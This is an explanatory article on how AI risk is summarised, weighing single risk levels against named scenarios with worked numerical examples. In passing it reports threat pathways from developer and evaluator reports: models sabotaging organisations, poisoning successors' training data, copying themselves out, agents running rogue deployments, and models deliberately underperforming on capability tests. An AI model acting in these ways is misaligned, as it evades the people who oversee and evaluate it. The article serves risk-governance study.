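# Overall Risk Levels and Specific Scenarios in AI Risk Assessment

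## What a risk level and a risk scenario are

An AI risk assessment is an attempt to work out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. A regulator can receive the result as an overall risk level or as a list of risk scenarios. A risk level is a single number, range or grade, such as "low", that stands for all the danger together. The regulator can compare this year's level with last year's, or with a risk threshold above which somebody has to act. A risk scenario is a described chain of events that leads from a source of danger, such as a model's knowledge of biology, to a specific harm, such as an epidemic. The regulator can see from a list of scenarios which events to prevent, but may still not know how great the overall risk is.

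Real assessments often include both risk levels and specific scenarios. The *Risk Report* issued in February 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a short grade to each of four kinds of catastrophic risk. It rated sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation that relies on it "very low but not negligible", and new kinds of chemical or biological weapon "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The report based the sabotage grade on eight named pathways, including a model poisoning the training data of its successors and a model copying itself out of the company and running on its own.

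By August, Anthropic had raised its risk level for catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act on aims their developers did not intend) from very low to low. It attributed the change to its own increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Readers could not have learned this from the risk level alone, because the level could also have risen if a new pathway to harm had opened or an existing one had become more likely.

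### Risk as a set of triplets

Risk analysts have had trouble agreeing on what "risk" means. Kaplan recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997) that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define the word. After four years, the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it.

Kaplan had by then offered one of his own, in the first issue of the society's journal. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. One answer to all three is a triplet. In an example from Kaplan's later talk, the scenario is a fire or explosion, the likelihood is 0.01%, and the consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and a dent in the firm's reputation. The risk is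 the whole set of such answers:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. This definition treats the risk as the whole table, including the scenario descriptions. Any calculation that uses only the probabilities and damage measures leaves out the answer to "what can happen?".

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than on the *Queen Elizabeth*. A dangerous capability in an AI model is a hazard in this sense. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that AI companies' safety frameworks set limits on capabilities, which are only the source of risk. Their models estimate how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to its end, and how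 much harm follows. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) likewise takes Kaplan and Garrick's triplet as a starting point for defining AI risk.

The table can also be drawn as a graph. If the scenarios are sorted from least to most damaging and their probabilities are added from the bottom row up, the running sum at each row is the probability of damage at least that great. Plotted against damage, these sums form a staircase. Kaplan and Garrick smoothed it into what they called a risk curve, because each scenario is a category ("pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes).

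Kaplan and Garrick held that the risk was the whole curve and that a single number was "not a big enough concept". They found it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because this treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match. With many scenarios, the sum of the products is the mean of the curve. They thought even one curve was too little, because nobody knows the true frequencies. A full statement takes a family of curves, from which an analyst can read, for example, that she is 90% confident that damage of a given size happens no more than once in a thousand years. They gave a method for reducing risk to a single figure, but warned that this causes "a great loss of information".

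### How assessors compress the triplets

Few decision-makers want a family of curves. To produce something shorter, MacKenzie (2015), in *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices*, recommends starting with a probability distribution over the possible consequences, then summarising it as a number, and then, if the audience needs it, translating that number into a score, letter, word or colour. Each step discards information, and assessors differ in where they stop and which number they choose.

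The most common number is the expected loss, which is the sum over scenarios of probability (or yearly frequency) multiplied by harm:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. This single number is easy to compare and add up across systems. But as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* points out, you can't recover the probabilities, consequences or contribution of any one scenario from it.

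An exceedance probability, one point on the risk curve, is the probability that harm in a given period will exceed a stated amount. Murray and colleagues want their models to support claims of this form, such as an X% probability of more than $Y in cyber damage in a year. Banks often fix the probability instead and calculate the corresponding loss, called value-at-risk. A 99% value-at-risk of $1 million means that losses stay at or below $1 million in 99 years out of 100. Neither figure measures how severe the harm could be beyond the chosen point. MacKenzie notes that two distributions can be identical up to that point, differ past it, and still get the same value. A variant called conditional value-at-risk partly addresses this by averaging the losses beyond the point.

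A risk level can also be a grade, expressed as a word, letter or colour. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, contrasts qualitative assessments, which yield adjectives such as "small", with quantitative ones, which yield a probability distribution of outcomes. The American Society of Civil Engineers grades US infrastructure by letter, and the US government used to publish the threat of terrorism as a colour. An assessor can calculate a number and convert it to a grade using published boundaries, or can simply judge the grade. Readers cannot tell from the grade alone which method the assessor used.

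A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and the assessor places each scenario in a cell. Murray and colleagues describe one for AI, by Wisakanto and others, with ten levels, severities from marginal to globally catastrophic, and bands that span orders of magnitude. Wide bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they are coarse. If each band covers a factor of ten, two scenarios in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. Because the assessor places scenarios one at a time, assigning a single cell to a whole system takes a further rule, such as using the cell of its worst scenario.

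The last form, a single probability of catastrophe, is an exceedance probability with the amount set very high. It can be derived from a survey. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assigned probabilities to levels on a severity scale for each of 24 AI risks over a five-year horizon. Taking only the probability at the top of the scale gives a probability of catastrophe, but it leaves out the experts' views on milder outcomes. The study reports averages of the experts' beliefs and warns against reading them as measured frequencies.

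Assessors could also report two or three numbers, such as a mean and two points in the tail. MacKenzie encourages this but concedes that when one system is better on the mean and worse in the tail, the reader has to decide which matters more.

### The event and the period

A probability is always the probability of some event, so an assessor who changes the event changes the risk level. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) begin with a weather example in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days. It may also mean that any given minute has a 40% chance of being wet, which makes rain at some point in the day close to certain.

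They then compare two events for an AI system: "this interaction causes harm" and "some interaction causes harm during the year". Some invented figures show how far apart the two can be. Suppose one conversation in a billion ends in serious harm, and that people hold three billion conversations with the system in a year. The first probability is 0.0000001%. The second, if the conversations are independent of one another, is about 95%. Both describe the same system, and its developer could truthfully publish either. Gasiola and colleagues worry that companies will choose the version that suits them, which they call "risk hacking", and suggest that assessors give estimates under several interpretations. (The Act's legal definition speaks only of a "combination" of probability and severity, so it does not settle the matter.)

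The risk level also depends on the length of the period. An attack that happens on average once in ten years has about a 10% chance of happening in any one year and about a 63% chance of happening within ten. A level stated without a period, such as "a 10% risk of a major attack", is therefore nearly meaningless.

A risk level also depends on whose risk is counted. Anthropic's February report addresses both the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A company could be right to call its added risk low even if the risk would be high were every developer like it.

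### Two systems with the same expected loss

An example with invented numbers shows what the compression can hide. System X is an AI model that makes four kinds of harm possible. The last column is a running total of the frequencies, starting from the bottom row, as Kaplan and Garrick did with probabilities.

| Scenario for System X (invented) | Events a year | Harm per event | Expected loss a year | Share of total | Events a year at least this harmful |
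|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 20 | $5 million | $100 million | 50% | 20.101001 |
| Hospital ransomware | 0.1 | $500 million | $50 million | 25% | 0.101001 |
| Power-grid attack | 0.001 | $40 billion | $40 million | 20% | 0.001001 |
| Pandemic | 0.000001 | $10 trillion | $10 million | 5% | 0.000001 |
| Total | | | $200 million | 100% | |

System Y has one scenario, the same $10 trillion pandemic, at 0.00002 a year. Its expected loss is also $200 million a year.

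A regulator who sees only the expected loss, or a grade derived from it, will treat the two systems alike. Yet X causes about $100 million in fraud losses in a typical year, while Y causes no losses in 49,999 years out of 50,000. Reducing the harm from X requires fraud controls and good backups at hospitals. Money spent on those measures would be wasted for Y, where prevention depends entirely on keeping the model away from people who want to make a pathogen.

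Fraud is the dominant contributor to System X's risk, accounting for half of the expected loss. Engineers use importance measures to rank contributors in this way. A pandemic is the worst case because it would do the most harm, but it accounts for only a twentieth of the expected loss. A developer who eliminated all the fraud could correctly report that it had halved the risk, even though the chance of a pandemic had not changed.

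Other summaries separate X from Y, but they differ on which is worse. The figures below are based on the assumption that events happen independently.

| Measure | System X | System Y | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss a year | $200 million | $200 million | Neither |
| Events a year above $1 billion | 0.001001 | 0.00002 | X, about 50 times |
| Events a year above $1 trillion | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | Y, 20 times |
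| 99% value-at-risk for one year | About $640 million | $0 | X |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | About $6 billion | $20 billion | Y |

Value-at-risk does especially badly here. Y's pandemic is so rare that it falls outside the 99%, so Y gets a value of zero even though its only scenario is a $10 trillion disaster.

The choice of event matters in this table too. X is about 50 times as likely as Y to cause a single event with more than $1 billion of harm in a given year, but about 280 times as likely to cause more than $1 billion of harm in total over the year. The second ratio is higher because two ransomware attacks and some fraud in the same year are enough to pass $1 billion, and that combination is more likely than an attack on the grid.

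The risk curves of the two systems cross at $40 billion. X is more likely to cause a given amount of damage below that point, and Y is more likely above it. Kaplan and Garrick drew a pair of curves for two designs and noted that, although the risks were clearly different, they could not readily call either one bigger. Ranking such risks requires deciding how much worse one large harm is than many small ones that add up to it. One formula MacKenzie reviews makes this decision explicit by raising each harm to a power α before multiplying it by its frequency, with α above 1 for people who especially dread large losses and below 1 for people who do not. At α = 1, X and Y tie. At α = 2, Y is about 20 times worse, and at α = 0.5, X is about 750 times worse. MacKenzie doubts that a group can agree on one value, since individuals differ in how much risk they will tolerate.

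## The case for a single overall risk level

People who want a single risk level accept that it hides the difference between systems such as X and Y. They still want one because a developer has to decide whether to release a model, and a regulator has to decide whether to allow the release. Both need to know whether the risk is too high, and they cannot tell that from a list of scenarios until somebody weighs the scenarios together.

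Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made this argument for the most capable general-purpose models in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and found that earlier work on AI had discussed the subject only in passing. They pointed out that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, even if it never states that level. For example, it might accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. Companies had not said how much risk they would tolerate. They had instead set capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards once a model has them. They had chosen these mostly by asking whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and had paid less attention to how likely that harm was.

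### Comparing the level with a limit

Koessler and colleagues proposed that companies and regulators also set risk thresholds, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. For example, a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

Other industries have worked this way for decades. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 years of non-stop flight. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the yearly risk that a plant kills a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate"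 to the benefit.

Koessler and colleagues expect such limits to discipline AI companies, because a company that sets its limit before it sees the risk estimate cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. The company can also measure cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it reduces risk the most. They admit, though, that it could do this with the estimates alone. A regulator who limits the risk itself doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which may soon be out of date.

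*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes comparison between developers as an important benefit of an overall risk level. Companies currently assess risk in such different ways that outsiders struggle to tell how much each one contributes to the total. The report proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards attached to each tier. Numerical tiers would also allow a "risk budget", under which a company chooses the cheapest safeguards that bring its system below the limit. In an example with arbitrary figures, a new way of making a model refuse harmful requests costs $500,000 and reduces what attackers can get out of the model by 10%. A company with figures like these for all its safeguards could choose between them.

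Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If their model predicts a tenfold increase in cyber damage and losses that year barely change, they know to review it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" could fit almost any outcome. This argument is good when applied to frequent harms such as fraud, but weak when applied to catastrophes. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year and an assessor puts it at 1 in 10,000. There is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, in which case the assessor will seem to have been right.

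Comparing AI with other industries is also difficult. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Other industries also disagree on how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. An AI regulator who wanted to copy an existing limit would have to choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

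### The addition argument

Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a catastrophe from a particular model. The developer lists 50 scenarios, finds that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year, and reports that every one of them is ten times below the limit. If the scenarios are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

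This is about 0.5%, or five times the limit, so the model is too dangerous by the regulator's standard even though everything the developer said about each scenario is true.

Testing scenarios one at a time also rewards developers for dividing them finely. A single scenario with a probability of 1 in 500 fails the test. If the developer splits it into 20 scenarios, one for each type of target, each can have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and pass. To correct for this by tightening the limit for each scenario, the regulator would have to know how many scenarios there are and what total probability she will accept, so she needs an overall level anyway.

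US rules on rocket launches have replaced separate risk limits with a combined one. According to Koessler and colleagues, the rules used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, they now set a single limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, for all three together. The total allowed risk hardly changed, since the old limits added up to 90 in a million. But a launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and almost no other risk is now allowed, when it would have failed under the old rules.

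Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is a share of a larger total. European guidance on the equivalent rule explains that regulators wanted no more than one serious accident from system failures in ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and allotted a hundredth of the total to each. An AI regulator who borrowed the one-in-a-billion figure would need a similar count to know what total risk it allowed.

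Risks add up across companies as well as scenarios. Caputo and colleagues stress that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies, while discussion tends to focus on each company's procedures. If five companies each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is again about 0.5%.

### Calculating a total from scenarios

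Adding up the scenarios requires a probability for each. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI described a method for estimating the risk from a scenario, using cyberattacks as their test case and dollars as the measure of harm.

After choosing a set of representative scenarios, they estimate four quantities for each: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They break the chance of success into the steps that an attacker has to complete and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Multiplying all four quantities gives the expected loss for a year. They do this once for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and again for attackers who have a model of a given ability. The difference is the risk that AI adds. A simplified example with invented numbers:

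| Ransomware scenario (invented) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per attacker a year | 4 | 6 |
| Step 1: get into the network | 60% | 70% |
| Step 2: take over an administrator's account | 50% | 60% |
| Step 3: spread to other machines | 70% | 80% |
| Step 4: encrypt the data | 80% | 85% |
| Chance that all four steps succeed | 16.8% | 28.6% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 |
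| Expected loss a year | $6.7 million | $25.7 million |

AI adds $19 million a year to this risk. No single input rises by more than half, but the expected loss nearly quadruples because the increases compound. A threshold for added risk should use the $19 million, not the percentage increase. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

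Murray and colleagues can fill in much of the "without AI" column from incident reports, case studies and historical rates. They rely on experts for the other column. They rank the tasks in a benchmark (a standard set of tests for AI models) by difficulty, then pick a task and ask the experts how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step of the attack if it had access to a model that could reliably do that task but nothing harder. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty and draw a curve through the answers. When a new model comes out, they can look up its benchmark score on the curve.

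Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the range contains the truth. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again, without having to agree. Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to each final answer. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as dollars they use a relative of it called PERT, whose mean is

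μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose an expert thinks that the average damage from an attack is most likely $200,000 but could be anything from $50,000 to $2 million. The mean is then $475,000. The expert's doubt about the upper end has more than doubled the figure that goes into the calculation.

The last stage is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. In each round it takes all the values from the same expert, so that one person's high estimates stay together. The losses form a distribution. If 90% of them are above $1 billion, Murray and colleagues can say they are 90% confident that the expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

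To check their review process, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert a scenario in which they had altered three of the twelve probabilities. He disagreed with all three. For one step, they had raised the most likely figure from 50% to 85%. He called their numbers "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The test is weak evidence because it involved only one reviewer, and they had warned him that some values might be false.

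A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried language models as estimators, prompting them to play cybersecurity professionals with different backgrounds. On the same scenario, the models gave much lower estimates than the human experts did of how useful a system that had mastered one hacking benchmark would be to attackers.

The method does not yet produce an overall risk level for an AI model. Murray and colleagues say they wanted a "total risk" number, but found that scenarios needed so much detail to be credible that they had to give up breadth. They suggest that regulators translate an overall threshold into limits for a set of representative scenarios. To do that, someone has to estimate what share of the total risk the set covers.

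### When risks are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of four steps 90% of the time, while the other half complete each step 10% of the time. The average success rate across all attackers is 50% at every step, and multiplying the four averages gives about 6%. But about 33% of attacks succeed, because nine in ten of the attackers who get past the first step are skilled and will probably get past the rest.

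Murray and colleagues guard against this by asking for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. The right answers in the example are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to 33%. But experts have to remember that most of the weak attackers have dropped out by step four. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, to a different assessor, to stop companies from steering the result. That could make keeping track of who has dropped out harder, and each assessor would need clear instructions to assume that the earlier stages had worked.

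The number of attackers and their chance of success can also rise together, since easy attacks draw more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it out for simplicity. Suppose attacks are equally likely to be easy, with 100 attackers and a 30% success rate, or hard, with 20 attackers and a 2% success rate. If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successful attacks is 15.2. Multiplying the average number of attackers (60) by the average success rate (16%) gives 9.6, which is more than a third too low.

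In other cases, assuming independence makes the risk look too high. An attacker with two ways into a network, each of which works half the time, has a 75% chance of getting in if the two are independent. The chance is only 50% if both ways always work against the half of companies that neglect their security and never work against the rest.

Expected losses can be added whether or not the scenarios are linked, but the probability of at least one catastrophe depends on how they are linked. For the 50 scenarios in the addition argument, that probability is highest, at exactly 0.5%, if no two ever happen in the same year. If they always happened together, it would be only 0.01%, and the model would pass the test of 1 in 1,000, even though the one bad year in 10,000 would bring 50 catastrophes. The argument is therefore weakest when the scenarios share a cause.

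Estimates for different scenarios will often be wrong in the same direction, because they all depend on tests of what the AI model can do. If the testers fail to bring out its full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every scenario looks safer than it is. Murray and colleagues think that including this possibility would affect the result more than any other parameter. They also expect to underestimate the total where a few extreme events account for most of the harm, because their ranges describe uncertainty about averages, not the spread of possible outcomes.

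### Asking forecasters for the total

Murray and colleagues concede that breaking an attack into small steps can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for, perhaps unconsciously, when answering a broader question. A top-down estimate avoids this by having experts judge how likely a catastrophe is by any route.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard in September on which four leading AI models answer that question. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Every week, each model searches the web, chooses what to read and submits a probability with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard reports the median of the four probabilities. The institute also put similar questions to a panel of human experts in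 May and June.

| Event | Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with AI as the proximate cause | AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| | Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | AI models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| | Expert panel | not stated | 4.2% | 10% |

The models' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is three times the experts' figure. The models' estimates range from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

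Individuals sometimes give much higher headline figures. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts its panel with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to whom it attributes a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. But in September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go really, really badly, which could include outcomes other than extinction. Extinction is a narrower event than the death of a tenth of humanity, so a 25% chance of extinction would imply an estimate for the broader event at least twelve times the panel's 2% for 2050. If Amodei also had in mind outcomes that kill far fewer people, the two figures may not conflict.

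Top-down forecasts are quick to produce and easy to compare with a threshold. The models' forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months at 0.01%, a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit in the addition argument. Their figure for 2030 implies an average of about 0.14% a year after those twelve months, which is over the limit. The institute also tested the effect of faster AI progress than expected. Each model's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 when progress over the next six months was set at the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast.

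The accuracy of the forecasts is much harder to judge. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's benchmark. This is some evidence in the forecasts' favor, but the benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known, and nobody has ever scored a forecast of an event that kills 800 million people. A developer would also struggle to act on the number. If it rose from 6% to 8%, the short rationales might contain clues, but no table would show which step had become easier or which safeguard would lower the figure.

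### Numbers in place of grades

Most published assessments of AI risk still state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. One of the most thorough so far is *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR examined whether the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them "highly robust".

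The executive summary gives no probability for either conclusion. Murray and colleagues' complaint about "significantly" applies equally to "plausibly". A regulator with a threshold would have to guess whether "plausibly" means 5% or 60%. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months and planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If the next report also uses "plausibly", readers will not know whether the probability has doubled or stayed the same. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" in August is similarly unclear, since the estimated risk could have risen by 10% or tenfold.

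A number would have let other people see how far they disagree. Any number METR gave would have rested on judgement, because there is no record of past rogue deployments to count, but the word METR used instead rests on judgement too.

Few developers have stated in numbers how much risk they would accept. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published ratings of five companies' safety frameworks, given as percentages of the maximum score.

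| Has the company stated the risk it will tolerate? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least in words | 25% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| At least as described scenarios with probabilities | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| With numbers for both severity and probability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

All five scored zero for consulting the public or regulators about what risks to tolerate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 90% for setting qualitative thresholds for indicators of risk, such as a model's capabilities. They had limits on capabilities but almost none on harm, much as Koessler and colleagues had found a year earlier.

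Koessler and colleagues expect that a numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. This is easy when the estimates are so uncertain, and expressing them as numbers would give them a "veneer of plausibility". Regulators would have to check the calculations and perhaps make their own. There is also little data on past incidents, and companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them.

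For these reasons, even advocates of risk thresholds do not want companies to base a release decision on a number alone. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. A company that crosses a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Caputo and colleagues want numerical tiers for risks such as cyberattacks, which have a long record of incidents. When the margin of error is too wide for numbers, they would have assessors describe a core set of harmful scenarios and place an AI system in a tier according to how much of each scenario has already come true.

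## The case for naming the scenarios instead

The main objection to a single risk level is that it is opaque. A regulator who reads "low", or "0.5% a year", may learn whether the risk is within a limit, but little else that helps her do her job. The opacity argument has four premises:

1. Very different dangers can have the same risk level.
2. A regulator can act only on particular pathways, attackers and safeguards, and a level names none of them.
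3. A level hides the assumptions behind it and how much the assessors knew.
4. People accept or reject a risk partly because of what kind of risk it is, and not only because of its size.

On this argument, assessors should report named scenarios instead of an overall risk level. Its premises are mostly true, but they are better reasons to publish both than to drop the level.

### Different dangers at the same level

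Systems X and Y have the same expected loss but could cause very different disasters. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, from AI tools that screen job applicants. By a common legal rule of thumb, a tool is unfair if it selects applicants from any group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose two tools both average 85%, but one varies more from one use to the next. In the paper's illustration, the more variable tool is over 60% more likely to fall below 80%. If both tools average 75%, the more variable one is less likely to fall below 80%.

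An employer could tell the first two tools apart if the assessor also reported the probability of an unfair result. Exceedance probabilities distinguish X from Y in the same way. But extra numbers can't distinguish every pair. Suppose one AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing an epidemic that kills a million people, and another has the same chance of causing a power failure that kills a million. Their entire risk curves are identical, so a regulator deciding only whether to allow the models could reasonably treat them alike. To make either one safer, though, she has to know whether it could cause an epidemic or a power failure.

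### What a regulator can act on

To lower a risk, somebody has to change the chain of events that leads to harm, for example by restricting who can use a model or improving hospitals' backups. In the 1970s, the US government's Reactor Safety Study calculated the risk of nuclear accidents. It found that, in one type of reactor, the largest contributor to the probability of a core melt was a problem with a check valve, which should let fluid flow in only one direction. An overall probability of a core melt could not have shown that the valve was the problem. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) says that the problem had by then been dealt with in the reactors that had it.

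But a regulator can act on a model as a whole as well as on pathways. She can refuse to allow it, delay it, or make its developer buy insurance. She also needs numbers to choose between pathways. The check valve stood out from a huge number of possible failures because the team had calculated how much it contributed to the risk.

Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reply in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that scenarios without numbers are not enough to set defensible thresholds or to weigh one policy against another. They also suggest that regulators may need separate risk models for separate questions. A regulator checking whether an AI system has crossed a threshold needs a model that is clear around that threshold, with cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates. Finding the most effective safeguard requires a model that gets the causes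 right, though rougher estimates may be enough.

Suppose an AI system would cause $50 million in damage a year under one risk model and $500 million under another, but under both, identity checks on users would halve the damage and a warning message would cut it by 2%. A regulator can confidently choose the identity checks over the warning message. But if her limit is $100 million a year, she still can't tell whether the system meets it.

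### Assumptions and strength of knowledge

Two assessors might each report a 1% chance a year of a serious accident, one based on twenty years of incident records and the other on the middle answer from three colleagues who disagreed. A reader who sees only the 1% can't tell which estimate came from the records.

The risk researchers Terje Aven and Roger Flage propose that assessors rate their knowledge as strong, moderate or weak and report the rating beside each probability. The rating depends on how reasonable the assumptions are, how much reliable data exists, whether experts agree, and how well people understand the process. The first assessor might report "1%, strong" and the second "1%, weak".

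Wilson and colleagues give the example of an assessor who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%. This means it is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than getting heads in one toss. The rating instead shows how much evidence supports that range, which helps the reader decide whether to act now or gather more data first.

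Assessors can do good work and still get a weak rating. Wilson and colleagues explain that a team with sound methods but only unreliable data will get one, even if its assessment is much better than that of a team with good data and hidden assumptions. They also report some agreement among researchers that readers find probabilities more informative and trustworthy with these ratings than with other statements of uncertainty. AI researchers often give neither probabilities nor statements of uncertainty. When Wilson and colleagues reviewed fairness tests of hiring tools, they found that only one of 21 common measures could express a probability, and that 75% of results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

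Even with the ratings, a regulator whose limit is 2% has to decide whether "1%, weak" is good enough. She could require weakly supported estimates to be at most a tenth of the limit, but she would have to choose that fraction herself. The people who made the estimate also assign the rating, and they may not want to call their own knowledge weak.

Like a risk level, a named scenario can hide how much the assessors knew, so scenarios need strength-of-knowledge ratings as much as levels do. For example, "Criminals use the model to shut down a power grid" could be based on a film or on a month of exercises with grid engineers.

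### The kind of risk

Wilson and colleagues note that people judge the size of a risk partly by how familiar it is and how much control they think they have over it. On its own, this shows only that people misjudge the size of some risks, which a good estimate might correct. The opacity argument also depends on the claim that people can know two risks are equal in size and still have good reason to accept one and reject the other.

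Lewis and colleagues quote a passage from the economist John Maynard Keynes that supports this claim. The naturalist Buffon had called a probability of 1 in 10,000 negligible because it was the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which healthy men of that age did not worry about. The historian Edward Gibbon replied by imagining a public lottery to choose somebody for immediate death, and asked whether we would feel perfectly easy if our name were on one of the 10,000 tickets. Part of the reason the lottery seems worse is that a healthy man has reason to think his chance of dying is below average. But many people would mind the lottery more even at equal odds, because somebody has decided to impose it on them.

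Jackson and colleagues cite the treaties banning chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as examples of this approach. These bans rest on the view that some risks are intolerable in themselves. Campaigners for "red lines" in AI want similar prohibitions.

A regulator could allow for these attitudes by setting a stricter limit for the kinds of risk that people mind more. She would then need a separate level for each kind, so the premise is a much stronger argument against a single overall level than against five separate ones. To combine the five into one, she would have to decide how many dollars of fraud are as bad as one death from an engineered virus, and many people would reject any answer she gave.

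### Three complaints about opacity

People who call a risk level opaque may mean that readers can't see what went into it, can't check it, or can't tell what to do about it, and these problems have different remedies.

Adding scenarios together hides what the total is made of. The assessor can fix this for readers who see the full assessment by publishing the scenarios in a table next to the total. But people who see only the total, in a headline or a minister's speech, still can't tell which scenarios it includes.

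Aggregation makes little difference to whether a reader can check a risk level. A list of 50 scenarios with unexplained probabilities is as hard to check as their sum. Assessors can fix this by documenting their data, assumptions and calculations clearly enough for an outside expert to repeat them. For some risks, this is only a partial fix. The details needed to check an estimate for biological weapons could also help an attacker, so perhaps only the regulator should see them.

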